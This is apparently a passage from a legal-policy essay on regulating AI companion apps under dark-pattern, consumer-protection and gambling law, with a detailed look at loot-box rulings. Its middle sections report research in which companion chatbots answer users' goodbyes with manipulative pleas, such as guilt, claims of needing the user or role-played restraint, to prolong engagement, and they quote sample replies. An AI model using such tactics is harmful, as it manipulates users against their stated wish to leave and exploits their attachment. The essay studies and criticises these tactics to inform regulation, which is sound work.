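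### Purpose, effect or revenue

A legislature could distinguish ElliQ from the clingy companion by how each operator earns money. This is the easiest difference to prove, since an inspector can read the price list and the accounts. New York pays for the ElliQ devices it gives out, so their maker, Intuition Robotics, does not earn more from users who talk longer. The company still has a reason to show high usage when its contract comes up for renewal.

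Flat subscriptions create equally mixed incentives. Every conversation uses computing power that the operator pays for, so the most profitable subscribers are those who rarely use the service. But those subscribers eventually cancel, which gives the operator a reason to keep them attached. A rule limited to companies funded by advertising would also have missed the GPT-4o update, because ChatGPT did not yet carry ads. Regulators can use a company's revenue model to decide where to look first, but it is too crude a test to define the wrong.

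Purpose is a better guide if it means the target the operator chose. Operators will rarely intend to manipulate users, let alone write that down, but they do record their targets in the reward formula, the figures used to decide which version to release, and memos that set growth goals. Courts can order companies to produce these records, and a statute could require companies to keep them.

Optimization for engagement is a poor way to single out companions because nearly every business wants its customers to come back, including makers of crossword apps. Shi and colleagues propose a narrower rule that would separate emotional support from engagement metrics, so that operators could not reward a model for prolonging emotional conversations. An inspector could check which data go into the reward. But their main finding is that emotional support often arises during ordinary tasks, such as drafting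 a difficult email. Operators would have to identify those moments before training, and they would make many mistakes.

The effect on users is closest to the reason for having a rule, but it is also the hardest to prove. Good evidence would come from a months-long randomized comparison that measured loneliness, time with other people and regretted spending as well as use. The comparison would also have to report results for vulnerable users separately, because harm to a small group barely changes the average. If 2% of users became one point lonelier on a four-point scale and nobody else changed, the average would move by only 0.02.

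Outsiders would struggle to run such a study, but large operators already have most of what they need. Meta, for example, typically gave each version in its tests 10% of the traffic. An operator could remove an engagement feature for a random group of users and follow both groups for six months. This would avoid deliberately exposing people to a design that the operator suspected was harmful, which would be wrong.

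Evidence of a companion's effect on users would also be relevant to what its operator knew. In 2020, when Replika ran on OpenAI's model, OpenAI's staff examined the app and saw users who said they depended on their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to chatbot users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

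The most workable approach would use a companion's optimization target to decide whether its operator must run these tests, then judge wrongdoing by the results. An operator that selects for return visits would have to find out how those visits affect its users, while ElliQ's maker could defend high usage with evidence that ElliQ owners walk more and see more of their families. This follows the logic of undue influence, which requires the stronger party to explain its conduct, and it puts the burden on the party that holds the data. Testing would cost a small operator a far larger share of its income than it would cost Meta, so the duty would need to apply only above a certain number of users.

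## What dark pattern law prohibits and how far it reaches companions

A duty to test the effects of engagement optimization would be new, but regulators already have rules against dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a website might add travel insurance to a customer's basket without asking. A companion can similarly manipulate a user through conversation, such as by making them feel guilty for saying goodbye. If dark pattern law already covers such conduct, companions need fewer rules of their own.

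### The American tests

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces it and needs to prove only one of the two. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to mislead consumers, whether by a statement, an omission or some other conduct.
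- Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a business targets a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
- The misleading point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's choice of a product or their conduct regarding it.

Under the definition Congress adopted in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice can meet this definition even if the business does not lie.

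Most disputes about companions would depend on whether there was "substantial injury". The FTC said in 1980 that this usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and that emotional harm is not ordinarily enough. It added that a small harm to many people can be substantial.

### Epic Games and Amazon Prime

Epic Games makes Fortnite, a free game in which players buy costumes and dances. In 2022 the FTC alleged that Epic used a confusing button layout and charged players after a single press, for example when they tried to wake the game from sleep mode or preview an item. Epic also locked the accounts of people who disputed charges with their card companies. The injury was the unwanted charges. Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds, and the order bars Epic from charging players through dark patterns or without their clear consent.

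A parallel case against Epic is more relevant to companions because the alleged injury had nothing to do with purchases. The FTC alleged that Epic acted unfairly by turning on voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers, some of whom were then bullied, threatened and harassed by strangers. Epic settled, agreeing to turn chat off by default for young players and to pay a $275 million penalty for breaches of children's privacy law. No court therefore tested the FTC's unfairness theory.

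The FTC sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership program, without their consent and made it hard to leave. Members had to go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel, a process Amazon internally called "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war.

The case against Amazon relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law on online subscriptions. It requires sellers to disclose the terms before they take billing details, get informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had taken billing details too early. Days later Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It also agreed to make cancellation easy and to provide a clear button for declining Prime, instead of making people click one that rejected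 free shipping.

That button is the closest thing in either case to a companion's plea, because its wording made people feel foolish for saying no. But Amazon used it to sell memberships, and the FTC could measure the injury in dollars.

### The European tests

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices, along with others that fall short of professional standards and distort consumers' economic behavior. A practice is aggressive if a trader's harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to lead them to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The directive defines a transactional decision as one about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right.

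Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions, whether or not a transaction is involved. It covers only platforms, meaning services that store material for users and spread it to the public, and it exempts most small companies. It also does not apply where the 2005 directive or the GDPR does. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that EU laws describe dark patterns with different verbs, including "coerce", "deceive" and "subvert", which has led to confusion about which law applies.

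Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

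The word "purposefully" in the AI Act's ban on manipulation seems to exclude a clingy reply that training produced without anyone intending it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, the ban may still cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The requirement of significant harm is a larger obstacle to applying the ban to companions. Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the drafters of the AI Act did not have relationships with conversational AI in mind.

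### What companions say when users leave

The best evidence on how companions react to a goodbye comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

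The main audit covered six popular apps, each tested 200 times. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the companion's reply. These are the "real farewells" in the abstract, though no real user was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, and was 31% for Replika. None of the replies was manipulative in the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation.

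About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that the companion would suffer. Some used role-play in which the companion tried to physically hold the user back. These replies came after four exchanges with a new user, so the manipulation did not require a long relationship.

To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned Jessie's answer to this and measured what people did next. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a similar ending and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

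| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Inclination to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

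Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The abstract reports an increase in engagement of "up to 14×", a figure that is large partly because people who received the neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing. The hint kept people for an extra 82 seconds and the declaration of need for an extra 26.

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger led people to write more, often to tell the chatbot off, but did not keep them there longer. Enjoyment explained none of the effects, which undermines the defense that people stayed because they were having a good time. Guilt explained none of them either, but the researchers had doubted that one short chat would create enough closeness for guilt, so the result is little evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion for two years.

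The hint was the most effective tactic, but it did not make people more inclined to quit or to think that the company deserved a lawsuit. A regulator that waited for complaints would therefore hear about the grabbed arm but not the hint. Repeating the audit would work better and is inexpensive. In a third experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so a rule on farewells would not need to require proof that a user was attached.

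### Dark patterns in the rest of the app

Much of the pressure in companion apps comes from buttons, prices and notifications. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five widely used apps: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. In November 2025 they recorded scripted sessions, from creating an account to buying and canceling a subscription, and marked every dark pattern they found. They counted 87 that distorted information, 100 that distorted choices and 89 others.

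Many of these patterns are familiar from online shopping. Subscribe buttons were large, while the option to decline was sometimes a tiny "X". Four of the apps did not clearly explain how to cancel. Other patterns depended on the user's relationship with the companion. Paradot told users that their companion was forming memories, then showed them a sales pitch when they clicked to see those memories. Replika placed the companion's avatar behind the subscription screen and had it react happily when users bought things for it.

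The researchers also told each companion they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most companions expressed sadness or asked for an explanation. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". These were single messages, so they provide more examples for the farewell audit but not reliable rates.

Rauh and colleagues counted dark patterns, which are not necessarily legal violations. Their definition covers any interface that benefits the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended, and they sometimes disagreed about when ordinary marketing became a dark pattern. But their results suggest that existing law can address many of these practices, because a hidden price or an obstructed cancellation is much the same wrong whether the subscription is for a delivery service or an AI companion.

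### One guilt-inducing reply

Suppose a woman tells a free companion app that she is going to bed. It answers with a line from the experiment: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" She stays for another 20 minutes, pays nothing and sees no advertisements.

Under the American deception test, the reply is false because the companion does not need her. The operator would argue that no reasonable adult believes it, just as no reader thinks the heroine of a novel is really in danger. That defense is good if the woman wrote the persona herself and asked for a needy boyfriend, but weaker if the app targets teenagers. Materiality is easier to prove than one might expect, because the FTC's definition covers conduct regarding a product, which includes staying in the app.

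People may also respond to a plea without believing it. Among participants who kept writing after Jessie said it needed them, just over half answered politely, as they might answer a person. One told it, "You take care of yourself too". The plea seems to work partly because people are polite, which makes unfairness a more natural legal ground than deception.

But unfairness requires substantial injury, and 20 minutes of lost sleep is unlikely to qualify. The FTC would need evidence that such replies took up a great deal of many users' time or endangered some users' health. The operator would also argue that she could have closed the app, but it would struggle to show that the plea had any benefit, since Flourish worked without one.

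The Digital Services Act would probably not apply if the app offers only private conversations, because such an app does not spread anything to the public. Linky and Character.AI could more plausibly count as platforms, because people publish characters there for others to use. The AI Act's ban requires significant harm, so it would not cover the reply unless the reply was part of a pattern with serious consequences, such as a user giving up her medication because the companion begged her to.

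The outcome changes if the user is trying to cancel a paid subscription. A companion that responds with an appeal to pity and makes her repeat her request obstructs her much as Amazon's extra pages did. US subscription law requires a simple way to stop the charges, and the European directive protects decisions to keep a product or exercise a contractual right. Existing rules therefore protect her much more when she tries to stop paying than when she tries to end a conversation and go to bed.

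### Is staying a decision that the law protects?

The answer is disputed under the 2005 directive. The law firm Osborne Clarke takes the narrower view that merely urging users to stay online longer does not directly lead to a transactional decision, so such designs are unfair only if an economic effect can be shown in a particular case. On this reading, the woman who stayed for 20 minutes has no claim.

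There is a good argument for reading "transactional decision" more widely. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a case about a laptop promotion in an Italian supermarket, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the decision to enter a shop is transactional because it is directly related to the decision to buy. The European Commission's 2021 guidance went further and counted the decision to keep using an online service, such as by scrolling through a feed. However, guidance does not bind courts, and entering a shop is closer to a purchase than continuing to chat with a companion is.

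The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write that Article 3(3) would make clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, turning an existing interpretation into law. For companions, this provision would resolve the most important uncertainty in the user's favor.

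This makes sense for services that profit from the time people spend on them. An operator funded by advertising earns more when the woman stays, and she loses an evening she had meant to spend asleep. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission's impact assessment also counts the value of consumers' lost time in its estimate that the proposal would prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year.

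Article 3(3) only adds the decision to stay to the decisions that the law protects. A regulator would still have to show a wrongful method, such as a false claim or undue influence, so the law would not prohibit a cliffhanger, which uses neither, merely for being absorbing.

The woman's case would still not be easy. Her companion's operator has power over something she may be attached to and used it to pressure her, which fits the definition of undue influence fairly well. But the pressure must also significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, and among participants whose later messages the researchers coded, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. A regulator would have a better case with evidence from long-term users, whom the experiments did not include.

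The proposal may help the most vulnerable users. Article 5(3) covers vulnerability caused by a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair someone's judgment. A recently widowed man might qualify, but someone with ordinary loneliness probably would not.

### Deceptive interfaces and the blacklist

Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act uses much of the wording of the DSA's ban on deceptive design but applies to every trader with an online interface. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that this would close the gap the DSA left for businesses that are not platforms. Article 10 would then cover a private one-to-one companion. The operator could still argue that a sentence in a chat is content and not part of the interface, but accepting that argument would be strange for a product whose interface is mostly conversation.

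The article prohibits interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or "otherwise materially distort" their economic behavior. An annex would blacklist designs that are unfair in all circumstances, so regulators would not have to prove their effect each time. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation.

Ten entries appeared in a draft that leaked two days before publication, as Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* reported. Three matter most for companions:

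- Making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up would cover an app that pleads with subscribers and hides the exit.
- Constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they have already made might cover repeated pleas after a goodbye, if saying goodbye counts as such a choice. A single plea would probably escape.
- Sending misleading notifications that suggest someone has contacted the user could cover an alert saying "Emma is waiting for you" when Emma is a persona and the app sends the alert on a timer.

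The notification entry shows how hard it is to apply a general list to companions. On a dating app, a message from an invented admirer is plainly a trick. But someone with a companion named Emma knows that she is artificial and may have asked her to write every morning. The entry applies more clearly to Linky, because Rauh and colleagues found that the app sent many unsolicited messages without clearly distinguishing human senders from AI characters.

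None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force, and the Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

### Switching off addictive design

Two recent Commission proposals, the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). For adults, the Digital Fairness Act relies largely on choice. Users would be able to disable features such as endless scrolling (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026).

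The leaked draft applied this approach to chatbots as well. It would have given users the right to turn off AI features that simulated a personal relationship to encourage people to keep interacting, according to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). The draft also covered autoplay, rewards for using an app on consecutive days, and notifications unrelated to the user's activity.

A legislature that requires an off switch should require separate controls, so that a user can stop a companion's pleas at bedtime and its unsolicited messages but keep its persona and memory. A single switch that turned off the whole relationship would work badly, because the relationship is what she came for.

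The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, rejects the whole category. ITIF (2026) argues that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also cover books and television. The first point is fair, and evidence of clinical addiction to companions is also thin.

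But a rule about farewells would not require proof of addiction. A user who tells her companion that she is going to bed has said she wants to stop, in words the operator's software can recognize, whereas an outsider can only guess whether someone who scrolls for two hours wanted to stop. A rule requiring the companion to accept a goodbye would follow the user's stated wish, so no one would need to decide how much use is excessive.

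Critics on the other side think users should not have to rely so much on off switches. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal leaves users with too much of the responsibility for avoiding manipulation. This is a serious problem with companions because the people who find it hardest to leave one are probably the least likely to look for the switch. All five apps in the evaluation by Rauh and colleagues had default settings that caused users to lose time, money or privacy.

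It would be better to set the default according to whether a feature has a legitimate use. Morning messages can help an isolated older person, as ElliQ's prompts may, so they could be off unless a user asks for them. A false claim that the companion will suffer if its user goes to sleep has no comparable use outside role-play the user requested, so users should not have to turn such claims off.

The KIDS Act would go further for children. Companions open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and the duty would extend to general chatbots. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. The farewell audit is a partial answer because it tests behavior an inspector can observe on the first day, but it cannot detect dependence itself.

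### The FTC and companions

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has studied companions more than it has taken enforcement action against them. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they develop and approve characters. The answers could help establish whether operators train companions to keep people talking, which outsiders can usually only infer.

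The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The study appears to still be open. That would not be unusual, since the agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its staff report until September 2024. Its more recent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, are part of a separate investigation.

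In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint with the FTC seeking enforcement against Replika. They alleged that Replika's advertising misrepresented scientific research and used testimonials from invented customers. They also objected to the app's design, including prompts to upgrade during emotionally or sexually charged conversations and blurred romantic images that led to a subscription offer.

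The complaint does not appear to have led to a public case. Anyone can ask the FTC to act, but the agency has no duty to do so and usually keeps its investigations confidential. If it did act, the allegations about advertising would be the easiest to prove, since a fake testimonial is deceptive whatever it promotes. The allegations about upgrade prompts would be the next easiest, because the prompts lead to payments. The allegation that Replika deliberately fosters emotional dependence would be the hardest, because the FTC would have to show that dependence is itself a substantial injury or leads to one.

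## What loot box rulings show about borrowing gambling law

Dependence is hard to prove, but gambling law largely doesn't require proof of it. A casino needs a license even if none of its customers ever becomes addicted, because legislatures have already decided that gambling is risky enough to control. That makes gambling law a tempting model for AI companions. Loot boxes show how well the model suits a digital product. They are video game items, often paid for, whose contents depend on chance, and regulators and courts have argued for years about whether selling them is gambling.

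### Stake, chance and prize

Most gambling laws require some version of three elements, which FKKS's *New York and Washington Take On the Final Boss of Loot Boxes* lists as consideration, chance and prize. Consideration is something of value that a player gives up to take part. A raffle has all three. A free prize draw lacks consideration, and a chess tournament depends too little on chance to count as gambling.

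Many of the European cases concern the football game FIFA, now called EA Sports FC, from the publisher Electronic Arts (EA). In its Ultimate Team mode, players build a squad to use in matches. They can buy packs of footballers without knowing whether a pack holds a star or a reserve goalkeeper.

Loot boxes obviously involve chance, so publishers dispute the other two elements of gambling, payment and a prize. They may sell boxes for a virtual currency and argue that it has no value, or tie the contents to one account so that nobody can cash them out. The currency argument is weak if players buy the currency with money, since a casino's customers also bet with chips. Publishers have had much more success arguing that contents nobody can cash out are not a prize.

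### Belgium, the Netherlands and Austria

Belgium's Gaming Commission took the broadest view in April 2018. Belgian law requires a game, a stake, the possibility of winning or losing, and some element of chance, even if it is secondary. Esports Legal News' *Austrian Supreme Court Declares FIFA Loot Boxes Not Gambling* explains that the prize only needs to have value to the player, even if it isn't worth money. A rare footballer in FIFA therefore counts as a prize because players want him. EA stopped selling FIFA's virtual currency in Belgium in January 2019, though it disputed the commission's interpretation.

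Enforcement was much weaker than the law. A study from July 2022 found paid loot boxes in 82% of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium.

The Dutch gambling authority also concluded in 2018 that FIFA's packs were illegal, and it later threatened two EA companies with penalties of up to €5 million each. A Dutch court agreed in 2020. Den Butter's *Dutch court rules in favour of regulator imposing penalties on EA* reports that the court accepted that FIFA is generally a game of skill but found that it contained a game of chance. Opening a pack takes no skill, and players could trade the contents on the game's own transfer market and on a black market.

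The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, overturned that ruling in March 2022. It held that the packs were part of a wider game of skill. Players obtained 92% of packs by playing instead of buying them, and the black market dealt mainly in whole accounts.

Austrian courts disagreed for longer. In 2023 two lower courts called FIFA's packs unlicensed gambling and ordered refunds of €338.26 and €10,800. Vienna's Higher Regional Court took the opposite view in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling in December 2025, in a case about a player who had spent around €20,000 on packs over four years.

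Austrian law defines gambling as a game whose outcome depends exclusively or predominantly on chance. The Supreme Court held that the packs cannot be separated from the rest of the game, in which players influence results through tactics and skill with the controller. It also considered that people usually buy packs to use in matches, not to make money, that the purchase is built into the game, and that players have no technical way to transfer the contents elsewhere.

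### The pack or the whole game

The Dutch and Austrian cases depended largely on what the judges treated as the "game". Chance decides everything when a player opens a pack, but the better player usually wins over a season of virtual football.

Judging the whole game makes some sense because players buy packs to equip a team, and a pack has little use outside the game. The wording of Austrian law also supports this view, since the outcome of a "game" more naturally means who wins the match than which footballer is in a pack.

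But the skill comes after the payment, and playing well cannot change what is in a pack already bought. A casino would still need a license for a roulette wheel it put in a chess club. The Dutch figure of 92% is also less reassuring than it looks, because it counts packs, and the packs that most players earn for free are very weak evidence of the risk to someone who buys hundreds. If gambling law exists to protect people from losing money to chance, it is better to judge the paid pack.

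### What counts as a prize in North America

American cases have depended more on whether the prize has value. In January 2023 a federal court in California dismissed a suit against Supercell over loot boxes in Clash Royale and Brawl Stars. *Loot Box Update* (Cote and Botros, 2023) reports that the court found no economic injury because the players had received the currency and boxes they paid for. The court also held that the contents were not a "thing of value" under California law, however much players wanted them. The federal appeals court for the region had already ruled that even an item people sell for cash does not count if the game's terms forbid the sale.

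The players also claimed that the boxes were unfair because they exploited the same mental weaknesses as gambling. The court rejected this claim because it rested on exactly the same conduct as the gambling claim, and that conduct was lawful. A plaintiff who relies entirely on calling a product gambling may therefore lose a good unfairness argument when the gambling argument fails.

Washington State defines a prize more broadly. Its statute counts a promise of free entertainment, or of more play without charge, as a thing of value. National Law Review's *Washington District Court Rules Against "Social Casino" Operator* reports that, under that definition, a court found slot machine games sold under the High 5 brand to be gambling, even though players could not exchange their virtual coins for money. A jury later awarded the players nearly $25 million, according to Fenwick's *Pixels, Pennies,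 and Punishments*.

New York's case against Valve could extend gambling law to ordinary video games. Valve publishes Counter-Strike, in which players buy a "key" to open a box containing a random "skin", a decorative weapon finish. Attorney General Letitia James sued on February 25, 2026, alleging that this is illegal gambling. Supercell's players could not lawfully cash out their winnings, but New York alleges that Valve itself enables players to transfer and sell skins. National Law Review's *New York Targets Valve's Loot Boxes as Illegal Gambling* (2026) calls this theory meaningfully different from earlier ones.

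Valve compares its boxes to packs of trading cards, but the comparison is of limited help. As FKKS notes, American courts dismissed the old cases against card makers without deciding whether the packs were gambling. Buyers had received cards for their money, so they had no loss to sue over. Card buyers also own their cards, whereas Valve's players only license their skins.

In May, Valve asked the court to dismiss New York's lawsuit, and Justice Nancy Bannon does not appear to have ruled yet. The state wants three times Valve's profits from loot boxes and an end to their sale in New York (PC Gamer, *Valve asks New York court to dismiss Counter-Strike lawsuit*). Valve also faces consumer suits in Washington, where a federal judge combined three proposed class actions in April (Adlin, 2026, *3 Valve 'Loot Box' Suits Merged, Hagens Berman To Rep Users*).

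A class action against EA over loot boxes in 77 games can go ahead in Canada. The British Columbia Court of Appeal has dismissed both EA's appeal against certification and a cross-appeal, as *Court rejects EA’s appeal of class action certification* (Khan, 2026) reported in June. Certification lets players sue as a group, but it does not establish that EA did anything wrong.

### Regulating the sale without calling it gambling

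Other authorities have avoided deciding whether loot boxes meet the definition of gambling. In January 2025 the FTC settled with the publisher of Genshin Impact, a fantasy game in which players pay for a chance to get new characters. The FTC alleged that the company had misled players about the odds and cost of rare prizes, hidden prices behind several layers of virtual currency, and collected young children's data without their parents' consent. It did not accuse the company of illegal gambling.

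The company agreed to pay $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent. It must also disclose the odds and exchange rates, and let people buy loot boxes directly with real money. No court tested the allegations, but the settlement changed how the game sells loot boxes, and no one had to prove that a game character is a "thing of value" under gambling law.

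Brazil's 2025 statute on protecting children online, which took effect in March 2026, bans loot boxes in games that are aimed at children and adolescents or that they are likely to use. The definition covers paid random items or advantages whose contents the player does not know in advance, so the ban applies whether or not players can resell them.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act takes a similar approach. Evans (2026) reports in *EU Digital Fairness Act would tighten rules on loot boxes* that Article 15 covers paid "variable reward systems", which it defines as virtual items offering random rewards. Adults could still buy these items, but sellers would have to disclose the odds and let every player switch the systems off. Sellers could not offer them in products directed at minors, or to anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be under 18.

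Article 14 would require sellers to show the real-money value of anything priced in a paid virtual currency, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The currency would be off for minors until a parent approved it.

Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, adds that the calculation would leave out bulk bonuses and promotions. Suppose a player pays €10 for 1,000 gems and receives 500 more as a bonus. If an outfit costs 1,500 gems, the seller would have to show its price as €15, which is what 1,500 gems cost without the bonus, rather than €10.

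Disclosing the odds is useful but easy to overrate. If the outfit a user wants has a 2% chance of appearing in each €3 draw, getting it takes an average of 50 draws, or €150, and about 36% of buyers would still not have it after 50 draws (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). Few people would work that out from "2%". A rule could require sellers to state the average cost of getting a particular item, which is much easier to understand.

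Telling players what is in a box may not reduce spending either. In 2021 EA introduced packs whose contents players could see before paying, and its chief executive reported that sales rose. Those sales were still fairer, because players knew what they were buying.

The difficulty with banning sales to minors is deciding which products are for them. The draft treats age ratings as evidence of this. Since June 2026, PEGI, the rating system for games in most of Europe, has rated games with paid random items at least 16. Industry groups read the draft as treating any game rated below 18 as directed at children. Petrov points out that if they are right, selling loot boxes would get a game rated 16, and that rating would make the loot boxes illegal.

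Those groups call the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate", and the German association objects that it applies the same bans to 6- and 17-year-olds. The European consumer organization BEUC had gone further in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), asking for a complete ban on paid loot boxes, which it called a "gateway from gaming to gambling".

In 2022, the British government decided not to bring loot boxes under gambling law and left the matter to the industry, whose trade association published its own principles a year later. A 2025 study found that only 23.5% of games disclosed that they contained loot boxes, and that games which broke the rules were still available six months after the researchers reported them. These findings and the Belgian figures suggest that regular checks matter at least as much as whether the law treats loot boxes as gambling.

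### How strong is the link with problem gambling?

Researchers have repeatedly found that people with gambling problems spend more on loot boxes. In a 2018 survey of 7,422 gamers by David Zendle and Paul Cairns, problem gambling was associated with about 5.4% of the variation in loot box spending (η² = 0.054), compared with 0.4% for other purchases in games (η² = 0.004). The difference suggests that something about the random boxes matters, since a general habit of spending in games would have produced similar figures for both.

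Esports Legal News cites several later studies. Among 1,155 adolescents aged 16 to 18, the association was stronger, accounting for 12% of the variation (η² = 0.120). An Australian study of 12- to 17-year-olds accounted for gambling with money and still found that the odds of problem gambling were 3.7 to 6.0 times higher among those who bought loot boxes. A 2021 meta-analysis of 15 studies found an average correlation of 0.26, which is small to moderate. Another study found that loot box spending was related to problem gambling (ρ = 0.33) but not to income (ρ = 0.02).

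None of these results shows that loot boxes cause gambling problems. People who already gamble too much may buy loot boxes for a similar thrill, or impulsive people may be more likely both to gamble too much and to buy loot boxes. British ministers cited the lack of causal evidence as a reason not to change gambling law.

Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark later followed young adults over six months and found that non-gamblers who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling. The loot box spending came first, which is some evidence that it led to the gambling, but impulsiveness could still explain both. BEUC's "gateway" claim is therefore possible but not established.

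Some rules depend less than others on whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or mainly attract people who already have them. Even if the boxes mainly attract these people, sellers are still taking money from people who find it hard to stop, which is a reason to protect them. A complete ban for adults needs stronger evidence because it also takes the boxes away from the many buyers who come to no harm.

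### Applying the elements to companions

Chance plays a part in nearly every companion's replies. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from several likely ones, so the same message can get a tender answer on Monday and a dull one on Tuesday. If a payment and some randomness were enough, every chatbot subscription would be a lottery. The elements give more sensible results when applied one at a time:

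| What the user pays for | Stake | Chance | Prize of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary monthly subscription | Yes | Only in how replies turn out | No |
| A random outfit tied to the account | Yes | Yes | Probably in Belgium, not in California |
| A random outfit that users can resell | Yes | Yes | Probably in most places |
| A random number of free messages | Yes | Yes | Probably in New York and Washington |

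The subscription is not gambling under any of the tests that courts applied to loot boxes. The user pays for a month of conversation and receives it. Some conversations may disappoint her, as some episodes of a television series may.

Random outfits and gifts differ because the user pays separately for each attempt. In Belgium, the remaining doubt would be whether dressing a companion counts as a game. In California, the operator would probably win for the same reason Supercell did. If the operator ran a market where users could sell rare outfits for cash, it would face the argument New York is making against Valve.

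Whether free messages count as a gambling prize can depend on small differences between statutes. New York and Washington both define "something of value" to include a promise of free entertainment or further play. An operator that sold $2 spins that award between 10 and 1,000 messages might therefore be running an illegal game in either state, even if nobody could turn the messages into money.

Companion operators would find it harder than EA to defend a paid draw by pointing to the whole product. The Dutch and Austrian courts could treat a pack as part of a game of skill because FIFA has matches and winners, which a romance with an AI lacks. The operator would have to argue that there is no game at all, and a judge might respond by looking at the paid draw on its own.

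The idea of a prize also fits companions poorly because an item, such as a jacket for the companion to wear, may mean a great deal to one user and nothing to anyone else. Under a test of market value, a more personal item is less likely to count as a prize, even though the user's attachment to it might be what keeps her paying for another draw. The Texas courts created a similar gap when they valued the Medlens' dog by what he would sell for. Belgium's test of value to the player avoids this gap, as do rules like Brazil's that do not mention value.

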